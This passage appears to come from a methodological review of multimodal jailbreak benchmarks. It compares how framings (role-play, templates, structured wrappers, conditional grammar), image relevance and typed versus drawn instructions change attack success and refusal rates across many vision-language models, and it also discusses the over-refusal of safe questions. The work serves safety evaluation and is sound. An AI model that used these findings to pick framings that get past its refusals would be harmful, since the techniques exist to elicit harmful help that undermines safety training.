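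Compliance with plainly worded requests varies too much between models for a researcher to guess it. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), it ranged from 3.7% to 58.8% across models. Those requests were for contentious opinions, not dangerous instructions, but with a gap that large, the same compliance rate under a given framing could be a steep rise for one model and no rise for another.

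Maple and colleagues' text-only benchmark comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, both as written and after rewording with known jailbreak techniques, so the original requests provide a baseline for measuring the effect of rewording. They analysed 11 of those techniques.

| Unsafe responses | Plain | Reworded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
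| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 hazard categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

Rewording accounts for nearly all of the unsafe responses about violent crimes, but it did not raise the overall rate for sexual content. The two categories look equally vulnerable to jailbreaks if only their reworded rates are compared. Only three of the 192 responses to plain requests about violent crimes were unsafe, and the rise after rewording is too large to be chance. The rate for sexual content fell slightly, which could easily be chance because the plain rate rests on 192 responses.

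The techniques also differ widely in effectiveness. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time. Wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text produced rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests. The two most effective categories resemble MMJailBench's story and structured templates, so both benchmarks support testing these kinds of wording. Only the results from Maple and colleagues show that the other techniques add little.

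These rates are rough because the automated judge makes mistakes. On a set of human-labelled responses, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Its false-positive rate across the whole benchmark is unknown but must be lower, since it flagged only 18.65% of reworded responses in total. If it flags safe responses more often when their format is unusual, some of the apparent effect of rewording comes from the judge's errors.

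Rewording a request can also reduce unsafe responses, as it did for three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6). Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, which their data can't separate. The model may not have processed the transformed request correctly, the judge may have misclassified the answer, or the model may have detected the jailbreak and refused. The same explanations could apply to the system-role template in MMJailBench, under which InternVL3-8B gave harmful help in only 0.07% of cases. That template might protect the model or confuse it, or the model might also refuse these requests when they are worded plainly.

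A plainly worded baseline is not difficult to include. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) had 440 plain unsafe instructions and added 20 linguistic variations of them. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) has a factorial design in which each of the four user-side wording factors has an "absent" level, so the grid includes requests with none of them. Adding a plain framing to MMJailBench's existing six would mean 2,720 more cases per model, an increase of one sixth.

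A good baseline would contain more than one plain wording, because grammatical form alone can change how often a harmful request succeeds. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful requests from commands into seven other grammatical forms, such as questions and conditional sentences, without adding a story or role. They sent the requests as text, without images, to 16 models, gave each model ten attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt worked. The conditional was the most effective form for every model, raising the success rate by 15 to 71 points compared with commands. These increases are upper limits because they use the best of ten attempts and the most effective of seven forms.

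Training seems to be part of the cause. Klerings and colleagues found that commands were heavily overrepresented in three public training sets, and that using more varied grammar in the training data cut the worst-case success rate from 85% to 8%. For this kind of wording, a factorial test can therefore lead a developer fairly directly to a fix. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) includes some of this variation in multimodal tests, with consultative, imperative and declarative requests.

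### One template per framing

MMJailBench uses only one template for each of its six framings, so its framing results hold only for those templates. A developer can still run the same test on successive versions of a model to see whether a known weakness has gone.

MMJailBench lacks the replication needed to estimate how much another template might change the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, included such replication, but varied the instructions to the judge, not the request to the model. The experiment crossed whether the judge assesses a response claim by claim or as a whole with whether the instructions give it an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three independently written versions, and one judge model used all 12 versions to score the same responses.

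For DeepSeek V3's responses, three versions of a single cell gave harmful-response rates of 13.3%, 15.3% and 33.3%. A calculation from all 12 rates for that model shows that 79% of the variance is between versions of the same cell and 21% is between cells. With only one version per cell, Zhang could have mistaken the effect of phrasing for an effect of personas or claim-by-claim scoring.

That 79% doesn't carry over to jailbreak framings, which differ from one another much more than Zhang's judge instructions do. But *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a related problem in tests of three templates for PAIR, an automated attack that refines a request over several rounds. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the best single template succeeded on 69% of requests after three rounds, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. Some of that increase comes from making three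 attempts instead of one. The study nonetheless concludes that different templates succeed on different requests, so testing one template underestimates what a method can do and may misidentify the requests it works on.

With several templates per framing, researchers could compare differences between framings with differences within them. They could also give each template a random intercept. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of language and modality in multimodal models, does this for its 363 stimuli. Even three templates for each of MMJailBench's framings would give a first estimate, though this would triple the number of cases unless researchers reduced something else.

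### No harmless requests

Every intent in MMJailBench is harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *PsychoSafe* (2026) makes this point about SORRY-Bench and also tests for over-refusal. GPT-5's rate of 2.17% shows that it rarely gave actionable harmful help in these cases, but not that it can tell a harmful story request from a harmless one.

The gap also affects how to interpret the effect of framing. A template might make a model worse at recognising harm or more willing to answer any request. Both raise the attack success rate but need different fixes. The developer has to improve the model's recognition of harm in the first case, whereas in the second the model may just be too cautious with one wording and too lax with another.

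Klerings and colleagues can distinguish the two because they also rewrote 100 harmless requests that sound harmful. The table gives their results for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

| Refusal rate, Gemma 2 (2B) | Command | Conditional sentence | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 100% | 76% | −24 |
| Harmless request that sounds harmful | 25% | 8% | −17 |
| Difference between the two | 75 points | 68 points | −7 |

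The conditional wording makes the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often. Its ability to separate the two drops by only 7 points, which is within the range of chance with 100 requests per cell. The harmful requests alone would show only a 24-point drop in refusals, which looks like a straightforward safety failure. These results come from one small text-only model. Most framings in MMJailBench alter a request far more than a change of grammar does, so they may well also affect how well a model recognizes harmful requests.

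Adding harmless intents to the MMJailBench grid would allow the same check for every framing. The best candidates are harmless versions of the existing intents, with the same topic and a similar level of detail, because unrelated harmless questions would again change several things at once. Sending them through all six templates would show, for instance, whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 had zero attack successes under the system role because it recognised harmful requests or because it rejected that template whatever it contained.

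## What does the picture contribute?

Attack success varies much less across MMJailBench's image conditions than across its framings, but that doesn't show that pictures matter little. A picture can affect the response in several ways, and testing each one requires a different comparison. With the typed question about bathroom cleaner and marble, comparing no image to a blank one shows whether the mere presence of an image matters. Comparing a photograph of a beach to one of the cleaner bottle shows whether relevant content matters. If it does, researchers need pairs of pictures that differ in only one property, such as readable text or sharpness, to find out which property is responsible.

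### Empty pictures and relevant pictures

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues compared MMJailBench's five kinds of relevant picture with no image and with three kinds of irrelevant image.

| Image condition | Attack success rate | Change from no image, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 34.8% | |
| Nature image | 35.5% | +0.7 |
| Noise | 35.5% | +0.8 |
| Blank | 37.0% | +2.2 |
| Dangerous scene | 43.2% | +8.5 |
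| Professional role | 43.6% | +8.8 |
| Work scene | 44.9% | +10.1 |
| Identity credential | 45.2% | +10.5 |
| Authorization document | 47.7% | +13.0 |

Without an image, the rate is 34.77%. Irrelevant images change it by at most 2.2 points, while relevant ones raise it by 8.5 to 13.0 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rise comes mainly from what the picture means, not from the presence of an image. The averages support this, but the pattern holds for fewer models than a reader would assume from them.

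The averages cover only four of the 16 models. Averaging the published rates for Step3-VL-10B, Doubao-Seed-2.0-lite, Gemma 3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduces all five relevant-image figures to two decimal places, whereas averaging all 16 models gives 44.0% to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues name the same four when they discuss the ablation, but they don't mention the restriction in their table of averages. The other 12 models have no published rate without a relevant picture.

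The average rise comes mainly from two of the four models, Step3-VL-10B and Doubao-Seed-2.0-lite, for which Wang and colleagues report large gaps between relevant and irrelevant images. The gap is smaller for Gemma 3 12B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a different pattern, with relatively high attack success when there is no image.

The no-image baseline is also not entirely free of images. Each model's rate in each condition is based on 3,264 responses (272 intents × 6 framings × 2 channels). Half of the instructions are therefore drawn, and a drawn instruction has to be delivered as an image. For that half, "no image" can only mean no picture besides the instruction, which weakens the test of whether an image matters at all.

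Other studies suggest that the effect of a blank image depends on the model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, report that a blank image raised the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28% on one set of plainly harmful requests. Across the ten models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, adding a blank image to a harmful request changed the refusal rate by almost zero on average, but the change ranged from −7.4 points (GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking) to +10.0 points (Qwen3-VL-2B).

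### Why the range for images looks small

The range that Wang and colleagues report for images runs from 0.8 points for GPT-5 to 11.3 for GLM-4.6V. It compares the five relevant conditions only with each other, so it leaves out any rise they share. If every relevant picture raised a model's rate from 20% to 60%, its range would be zero.

In the four-model ablation, the averages span 4.5 points across the relevant pictures and 13.0 points when the no-image condition is included. Leaving out that condition therefore understates the effect of pictures by a factor of nearly three. Framing still has a much larger range, with average rates for the six templates spanning 53 points on the same four models.

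Wang and colleagues also describe the visual effects as consistently positive across models. The ranges can't support that claim, because a range is positive whenever any two conditions differ.

### Do documents work because they suggest authority?

Authorization documents have the highest rate on all four models in the ablation, and Wang and colleagues suggest that signs of authority make a request seem legitimate. Across all 16 models, documents have the highest rate on eight and the lowest on two (GLM-4.1V-9B and Gemini 3 Flash), and their average lead over the next condition shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.6.

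Wang and colleagues used the image generator FLUX.2 for documents and credentials, because it could produce coherent text, and Z-Image Turbo for scenes of danger, work and professional roles. An authorization document therefore differs from a work scene in generator, layout and readable text, as well as in authority. The text might raise compliance by giving the model more context for the task, even if the model doesn't treat the document as official.

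Identity credentials provide a partial check because they come from the same generator and also carry text. Across all 16 models they average 46.0%, against 46.1% for work scenes, so the generator and the text don't reliably raise the rate by themselves. But credentials are also supposed to convey authority, so this result counts equally against the authority explanation. A more direct test would compare an authorization document with an equally legible document from the same generator that authorizes nothing, such as a receipt.

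Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Gemma 3 12B. They found that its internal representations of requests with documents and requests with dangerous scenes diverge in the later layers. A direction they fitted on some examples also separated new ones in every harm domain. This shows that the model represents the two kinds of picture differently, as one would expect of any model that can read. They report no experiment that alters this direction and measures whether refusals change, so its role in compliance is unknown.

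### Refusals with ordinary and harmful pictures

ViSafe-Eval, the crossed test set in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measures refusals instead of successful attacks. It covers 472 harmful intents, with about 11,300 cases for each of ten models. The eight image conditions are no image, a blank image, noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture that matches the intent, and three versions of the request written as text in the image. The query is either the harmful request, an unrelated safe question, or a fixed neutral request for the steps of whatever activity the picture shows. GPT-4o decides whether each response is a refusal.

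The table gives four contrasting models and the average of all ten, calculated from the published rates.

| Refusal rate | Harmful query, no image | Harmful query, ordinary photograph | Harmful query, harmful picture | Safe query, no image | Safe query, ordinary photograph | Safe query, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 6.1% | 37.1% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 24.8% |
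| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 1.8% | 19.2% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 77.3% | 67.8% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Average of ten models | 92.6% | 95.0% | 90.9% | 2.6% | 13.9% | 18.0% |

Adding a harmful picture to a harmful query changes the refusal rate by 5 points or less in seven of the ten models. The refusal rate of GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking falls by 11.4 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model in the earlier worked example, also refuses less often. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B refuses more often with any image, even a blank one.

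Nine of the ten models refuse harmful queries less often with the harmful picture than with an ordinary photograph, and the tenth refuses them equally often. The average drop is 4.1 points. Several of the individual drops are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in nine models, even allowing for the overlap between them: several come from the same family, and all were tested with the same pictures.

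Nine of the ten models refuse less than 26% of the time when a safe query is paired with a harmful picture. The researchers take this as evidence that refusals depend mainly on the text. This is a weak test of that claim, because a safe question is still safe beside a violent picture, and the right response is to answer it.

Many refusals of safe queries also occur without harmful content. Adding ordinary photographs raises the average refusal rate from 2.6% to 13.9%, and in five models the rates for ordinary and harmful pictures differ by at most 2 points. Qwen3-VL-32B is the clearest exception, with 8.8% for ordinary photographs and 24.8% for harmful pictures. The ordinary photographs are unrelated to the questions, so some models may be refusing because of the mismatch.

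The neutral query is a better test of whether a model responds to harm in a picture, because the picture supplies the request. Refusal rates with harmful pictures range from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, and nine of the ten models refuse more than half the time. Most of these models therefore seem to respond to what the picture shows, but the published results give no refusal rate for ordinary photographs with this query, so some refusals may reflect caution about a vague request.

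A low rate on the neutral query is also hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues point out that a picture can show a weapon or violence but can hardly show fraud or a breach of privacy. A model that answers may not have understood what the user wanted.

A second line of evidence comes from switching off "safety neurons", single internal features that the researchers had linked to refusal. Switching off the 48 to 130 neurons they found with text cut refusals of harmful queries by 43 points on average. Switching off the neurons they found with images, at most nine per model, changed the refusal rate by about 1 point.

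Wei and colleagues argue that a picture can still weaken refusals, even when the model detects the harm. In three models, they found that the internal representations of refused requests, answered harmful requests and harmless requests formed three separable groups. The answers to harmful requests often included safety warnings. The researchers measured how far adding an image shifted a request's representation from the refused group towards the answered harmful group. The separation alone is modest evidence, because they defined two of the groups by the models' responses. Removing the shift towards the answered harmful group made the models safer in their tests, which is stronger evidence.

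### A ceiling built into the requests

ViSafe-Eval kept only intents that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so the average refusal rate without pictures had to be at least 80%. It was 92.6%, which leaves little room for pictures to increase refusals. A rate this high can also mask a modest shift towards compliance.

The rule removed 520 of the 992 candidate intents, each of which at least three models had failed to refuse. These include the borderline requests, where a picture could most easily change a model's decision. The builders acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to requests that models mostly refuse. A finding that pictures barely matter for those requests can't be extended to the discarded ones.

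### Which property of the picture matters?

Chen and colleagues varied images from published attacks to find which property was responsible. Their five main models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

The first check was whether the images contributed to the attacks at all. GPT-4o gave harmful help with 1.3% of the bare requests, 0.0% when a harmless unrelated image came with them, and 28.4% with one type of attack image. The pattern was similar on the other models, except GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. But the attack images also contain text from the request, so this increase doesn't show that the pictures in them matter.

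Chen and colleagues also tested whether visual complexity explains why these attacks succeed, as some earlier work had proposed. They used one, three or nine distinct background pictures and kept the rest of the image fixed. The attack success rates on Gemma-3-4B were 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%, respectively. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

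Two earlier versions of this experiment seemed to show a large effect of image complexity. In one, the rate on Gemma-3-4B rose from 2.9% to 45.7% as the number of image regions increased. Chen and colleagues then discovered that the written part of the request was visible only in the fullest images, so the apparent effect of complexity could have come from the model being able to read the request.

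On Gemma-3-4B, two changes of layout and filling raised success by 9.5 and 7.0 points. Each change altered several measured properties at once, so Chen and colleagues don't attribute either increase to a single cause.

Their relevance experiment shows the same difficulty in more detail. They kept the layout and written text fixed and changed only the surrounding pictures. The table gives four properties of the resulting images. Entropy measures how varied the pixel values are, and the similarity score comes from CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text.

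| Surrounding pictures | Entropy (bits per pixel) | Compressed size | Similarity to the request | Source | Attack success, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5.97 | 166 KB | 0.197 | Random noise | 19% |
| Unrelated photographs | 6.40 | 131 KB | 0.187 | Photographs | 24% |
| Relevant scenes | 6.62 | 115 KB | 0.254 | Image generator | 29% |
| Relevant scenes, shuffled between requests | 6.62 | 115 KB | 0.196 | Image generator | 17% |

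Success rises when relevant scenes replace unrelated photographs, but all four properties change at once, and statistical adjustment can't separate their effects. The three conditions (noise, unrelated photographs and relevant scenes) provide only two independent differences, which is too few to determine four effects. Chen and colleagues also fitted a regression on several image properties, but it nearly lacked a unique solution because the properties hardly varied within each condition.

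The shuffled scenes solve most of this problem. Chen and colleagues gave each request a scene they had generated for a different request, so the set of pictures stayed the same and only the match between picture and request changed. Entropy, compressed size and source are practically identical in the last two rows. With three answers per prompt, shuffling lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 11.9 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.0).

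Most of the shuffled scenes (84%) came from a different category of harm, so the model might have reacted to two harmful topics at once. When Chen and colleagues shuffled again within categories, the rate still fell, from 23.2% to 14.3%. The difference in category therefore can't explain the whole effect.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, shuffled scenes also had a success rate 7 points lower than unrelated photographs. Part of the 12-point gap may therefore arise because an off-topic harmful scene makes the model more cautious, rather than because a matching scene makes it less cautious. Chen and colleagues list generated harmless scenes as a control they have not yet run.

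The evidence is weaker outside Qwen3-VL-8B. Shuffling lowered the rate by 2 points on GPT-4o, 3 on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and 6 on Gemma-3-4B, but none of these drops was significant. The design can miss effects of this size, so relevance may have a small effect on these models or none.

Gemma-3-4B's attack success rates also don't follow a simple rule about relevance, and no single property in the table explains their order. The rate was 73% with noise, 66% with relevant scenes and 41% with unrelated photographs. Blurring the photographs raised it from 41% to 55%, which suggests that sharp unrelated photographs interfere with the attack. But shuffled scenes, which are equally unrelated to the request and not blurred, gave 60%.

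Wei and colleagues found a more regular pattern on LLaVA-1.5-7B when they mixed noise into relevant generated pictures at four strengths. Attack success rose as the harmful content became clearer. This is evidence that content matters, but reducing the noise also changes sharpness and compressed size, so this experiment, too, cannot isolate the effect of content.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in the relevance experiment are mostly uninterpretable. All 313 requests with noise pictures returned empty responses or provider errors, so the 0% success rate doesn't reflect the model's own decisions. The provider also intercepted 42% of requests with relevant scenes but only 4% of those with unrelated photographs. Overall success was lower with relevant scenes (22%) than with unrelated photographs (32%), but among requests that the provider let through, it was higher with relevant scenes (about 38%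 versus 33%). Such interception might also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 had relatively high attack success without an image in MMJailBench, where Wang and colleagues accessed it through its official interface, though they don't report whether any requests were intercepted.

The measured properties are of little use as a filter, either. Chen and colleagues tested whether compressed size could distinguish parts of attack images from ordinary web images. A threshold that caught 80% of the attack parts would also have flagged 67% of the web images.

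### How far do the studies agree?

Measured in odds, the picture's effect is at least as large in ViSafe-Eval as in MMJailBench, though it is smaller in percentage points. Much of the difference in points comes from the starting rates. In MMJailBench, relevant pictures raise attack success by 8 to 12 points over nature images, which multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 1.4 to 1.7. In ViSafe-Eval, replacing ordinary photographs with harmful pictures raises the average share of harmful queries that models don't refuse by 4.1 points, from 5.0% to 9.1%. This multiplies the odds of a non-refusal by 1.9, or by about 2.0 without Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the two models with the largest drops in refusals.

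These factors are only roughly comparable. A response that isn't a refusal may still not give the actionable help that MMJailBench counts as a success. MMJailBench also puts every request in a jailbreak framing, while ViSafe-Eval sends plain requests that most models refuse. The two benchmarks aren't fully independent either, because both took some of their intents from MM-SafetyBench.

Qwen3-VL-8B allows the best comparison because it appears in all three studies. In ViSafe-Eval, it failed to refuse about 1 of 472 harmful queries with an ordinary photograph and 9 of 472 with a harmful picture. Chen and colleagues found a 12-point effect in the same direction on this model. MMJailBench can't add to the comparison because it has no published rate for Qwen3-VL-8B without a relevant picture.

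The studies provide much less evidence about the cause. In MMJailBench and ViSafe-Eval, the relevant or harmful pictures differ from the ordinary ones in topic, harmfulness and often source. Only the shuffled scenes use the same set of pictures throughout, and they had a clear effect on one model. Nobody has corroborated the explanation from authority, because neither ViSafe-Eval nor Chen and colleagues' experiments included authorization documents or credentials as a condition.

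## Does it matter whether the instruction is typed or drawn in the image?

In MMJailBench, instructions drawn in an image succeeded less often than typed ones. By contrast, FigStep's results encouraged the belief that drawing an instruction gets it past a model's refusals, and *QuISE* (2026) still describes that method as a way to bypass safety training on the text side.

Wang and colleagues tested every combination of intent, framing and picture with the instruction typed and with it drawn in the image. The typed instructions also came with a relevant picture, so both versions include an image.

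| Channel | Responses | Misread | Attack success | Attack success among understood cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 130,560 | 0.37% | 50.70% | 50.89% |
| Drawn | 130,560 | 4.14% | 40.59% | 42.34% |

Typed instructions lead by 10.1 points overall. They also lead in each of the 18 harm scenarios that make up the nine domains, by margins from 5.8 points (unlicensed medical and legal advice) to 12.5 points (disinformation).

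### A misread instruction looks like a safe response

A drawn instruction can fail simply because the model can't read it. To detect this, GPT-5 also flagged responses that showed no grasp of the task, such as those that only transcribed the image, repeated the prompt or made no sense. Wang and colleagues use the flags to calculate a conditional attack success rate:

conditional rate = successes / (all cases − misread cases)

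For drawn instructions this is 40.59 / (100 − 4.14), or 42.34%. The gap between the channels shrinks only from 10.1 to 8.5 points.

The conditional rate can mislead because the channel affects which cases stay in the denominator. Suppose a model receives 50 short and 50 long harmful requests in each channel, and helps with 20% of the short ones and 80% of the long ones it understands, whether they are typed or drawn. It understands all the typed requests and helps with 50 of the 100. It misreads half of the long drawn ones, so it helps with 10 short and 20 long requests out of the 75 it understands, a conditional rate of 40%. Drawing seems to make the model safer by 10 percentage points, although it makes no difference to any request the model understands. If the model misread half of the short drawn requests instead, the conditional rate would be 60%, and drawing would seem to make the model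 less safe by 10 points.

A fairer comparison would use only the requests that a model understood in both channels. MMJailBench's matched cases allow this without collecting new responses, but the published rates don't include this comparison.

Even if every drawn case flagged as a misreading had been a successful attack, the drawn rate would be 40.59 + 4.14 = 44.73%, still below 50.70%. The flagged misreadings therefore can't explain the whole gap. For misreading alone to explain it, models would have to misread about 20% of drawn instructions, five times the 4.14% that were flagged.

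The bound assumes that GPT-5 flagged misreadings correctly. Human experts agreed with 96.3% of its labels, but high agreement is easy to reach when misreadings are rare. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false flags, is more informative. It averages 0.85 over the two labels. Together, the two figures imply that, per 1,000 checked responses, GPT-5 and the experts agreed on slightly fewer than 50 misreadings and disagreed on 37 responses. Even if all 37 were misreadings that GPT-5 missed, and it missed misreadings of drawn instructions at the same rate, the bound would rise only to about 48%.

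The experts may also miss some misreadings, because a short refusal looks the same whether the model read the whole instruction or only one alarming word.

### Three models account for most of the gap

The size of the gap varies from 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 50.5 for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Wang and colleagues don't publish the direction of each model's gap, but some of the directions follow from the averages, assuming that both use the same attack success rate:

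1. Without regard to direction, the 16 gaps add up to 212.5 points, a mean of 13.3.
2. With direction, the mean is 10.1 points, so the gaps add up to about 161.8.
3. The difference, 50.7, is twice the combined gap of the models on which drawn instructions succeed more often. Their gaps therefore total about 25.4 points.
4. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each have a gap larger than that, so typed instructions must succeed more often on all three. No other gap exceeds 19.9 points, so drawn instructions must succeed more often on at least two of the other models.

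Each model's average rate then gives the rates for the two channels.

| Attack success rate (arithmetic) | Typed | Drawn | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 66.7% | 16.2% | 50.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.3% | 18.7% | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.2% | 12.9% | 34.3 |
| Average of the other 13 models | 49.5% | 46.3% | 3.3 |

Three models produce about three quarters of the overall gap. For the other 13, the average difference is small, partly because effects in opposite directions offset each other. Typed instructions lead in all 18 scenarios, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same three models contribute to every scenario.

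The bound on misreadings holds for the pooled rate but not for any one model. GPT-5 flagged about 5,400 drawn cases. If most of them came from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, misreading could explain that model's entire gap of about 4,100 responses. With a misreading rate for each model, developers could tell whether their model is safe or reads badly.

### Evidence that drawing helps an attack

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found the opposite effect with questions from MM-SafetyBench. They moved the whole instruction into the image and compared this with the benchmark's four original conditions, using one model each from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families. Attack success rose by 7.0 points on average and increased in 126 of 156 comparisons. These comparisons share models and questions, so they amount to far fewer than 156 independent tests.

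The rise was 11.6 points relative to the typed question alone, but that comparison also adds an image. Relative to the three conditions that already had an image, the average rise was about 5.5 points. Those images already showed the question's key phrase, as a picture or as text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delivery channel either.

Wording may explain the conflict with MMJailBench, which puts every request in a jailbreak framing, whereas MM-SafetyBench asks its questions plainly. In FigStep's ablation, changing the wording reversed the effect of drawing the instruction on one model. But the two newer studies also differ in models, layouts and scoring. Wang and colleagues report the gap between channels by model and by scenario, but not by framing. A table of framing by channel would show whether drawing weakens some of their templates more than others.

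A general tendency to follow drawn text over typed text doesn't seem to explain the results. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 13 models harmless passages, typed or drawn, that contradicted the answers the models would otherwise give. On one of the two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the drawn passage 32 points more often than the typed one, while two LLaVA models followed the typed passage 9 and 16 points more often. Yet in the safety test, drawing the text raised attack success most for LLaVA, by 9.3 points.

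*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) reports attack success of 47.18% when the text expresses the harmful intent and 32.25% when the image carries the risk. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the channel. The image cases include pictures that only show something harmful, so the two conditions also differ in how explicit the request is.

### Do models refuse drawn requests?

ViSafe-Eval also tests images with the harmful request written in them. The table gives refusal rates from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* for the plain black-on-white version, with averages calculated from the published rates for ten models.

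| Typed text | Image | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | None | 92.6% | 79.2–99.6% |
| Harmful request | Blank | 92.5% | 71.8–98.5% |
| Harmful request | Same request, drawn | 89.4% | 67.8–98.8% |
| Neutral request for steps | Harmful picture | 65.3% | 10.4–93.4% |
| Neutral request for steps | Harmful request, drawn | 87.5% | 61.7–100% |
| Unrelated safe question | Blank | 4.6% | 0.9–15.3% |
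| Unrelated safe question | Harmful request, drawn | 29.2% | 10.6–59.9% |

With the neutral request, all ten models refuse drawn text more often than harmful pictures. The difference is largest for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which refuses 10.4% of the pictures and 61.7% of the drawn requests. Every model also refuses more safe questions when they come with drawn text than with a blank image, and for Qwen3-VL-32B the rate rises from 0.9% to 54.5%. These models read the drawn request and often refuse because of it, which contradicts the strong version of the early belief. The comparison with pictures is weaker evidence about the channel, because a written request is also more explicit than a picture.

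In the rows with a typed harmful request, the request is in the text whatever the image contains, so a model can refuse without reading the image. Comparing a blank image with one that has the request drawn in it therefore shows the effect of adding a second copy of the request, not of moving it from text to image. The second copy lowers refusals in nine of the ten models, by 3.1 points on average, and by 9.4 points on InternVL3.5-8B.

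The closest comparison to a swap is between the harmful request typed without an image and the same request drawn beside the neutral one. Refusals fall from 92.6% to 87.5%, but at least three other things could affect that difference. The drawn version adds an image and a typed line that asks for detailed steps. The researchers also chose intents that were often refused when typed, which makes a fall more likely in any other condition. Finally, their judge counts a generic non-answer as a refusal, so a model that can't read the text may appear to refuse it, which would hide part of a fall.

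This fall in refusals doesn't contradict the lower attack success in MMJailBench, because misread instructions can lower both rates.

### What a clean swap must hold fixed

A fair comparison requires drawn text that the model can understand as easily as typed text. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), the choice of font changed accuracy on ordinary tasks by up to 47 points, with handwriting the worst, and most models did much worse below half resolution. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found an average accuracy gap of 15.2 points between typed and drawn questions on knowledge tasks without other images, but large, clean lettering nearly closed it. Lettering can also affect refusals. In ViSafe-Eval, Gemma 4 31B refused 32.1% of safe questions when the image showed harmful words in plain text, but 13.6% when it showed the same words in poster style.

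Researchers can check legibility separately by asking each model to copy out the drawn text, or to answer harmless questions drawn in the same style. They can then compare the channels using only the requests the model can read. This comparison uses the same requests for both channels, unlike the conditional success rate.

The typed and drawn versions also need the same layout, including line breaks, lists and emphasis. Lee and colleagues found that colouring a whole drawn passage red, or giving it a yellow background, hardly changed how models used it. Highlighting only the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect. If drawing an instruction also makes its key phrase stand out, the measured difference includes the effect of emphasis.

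Image area and resolution can matter even more. When Lee and colleagues fed images to Qwen2.5-VL in the small 336-by-336-pixel views that LLaVA uses, it switched from favouring drawn passages to favouring typed ones. With the same weights and passages, its score fell from +9.7 to −37.2 on a scale from −100 (follows only typed passages) to +100 (follows only drawn ones).

Image size can affect refusals even when the image contains no text. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged a blank canvas from 256 to 1,536 pixels a side, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on the harmless but sensitive-sounding questions rose by 16 percentage points. There was no such rise when they padded the typed text to take up as much of the model's input as the canvas. This matters for MMJailBench, where the drawn version combines an image of the text with the relevant picture. Switching from typed to drawn instructions may therefore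 also change the total image area or the picture's share of it.

A drawn instruction always comes with an image, so a grid with a "no image" level can't have a drawn cell at that level. Comparing typed text alone with drawn text mixes the effect of drawing the instruction with the effect of attaching an image, and the latter can be large. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a blank canvas raised attack success on Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81% and lowered it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 0%. Typed text with a blank canvas of the same size as the drawn image is the better baseline.

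Every version of the marble question would have an image with the same two-panel layout. The upper panel would show the cleaner bottle or stay blank, and the lower panel would contain the question or stay blank. The short typed line that points the model to a drawn question can itself change the response, so the typed version needs an equally short line pointing to the typed question.

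## How can a benchmark show that a model used both the image and the text?

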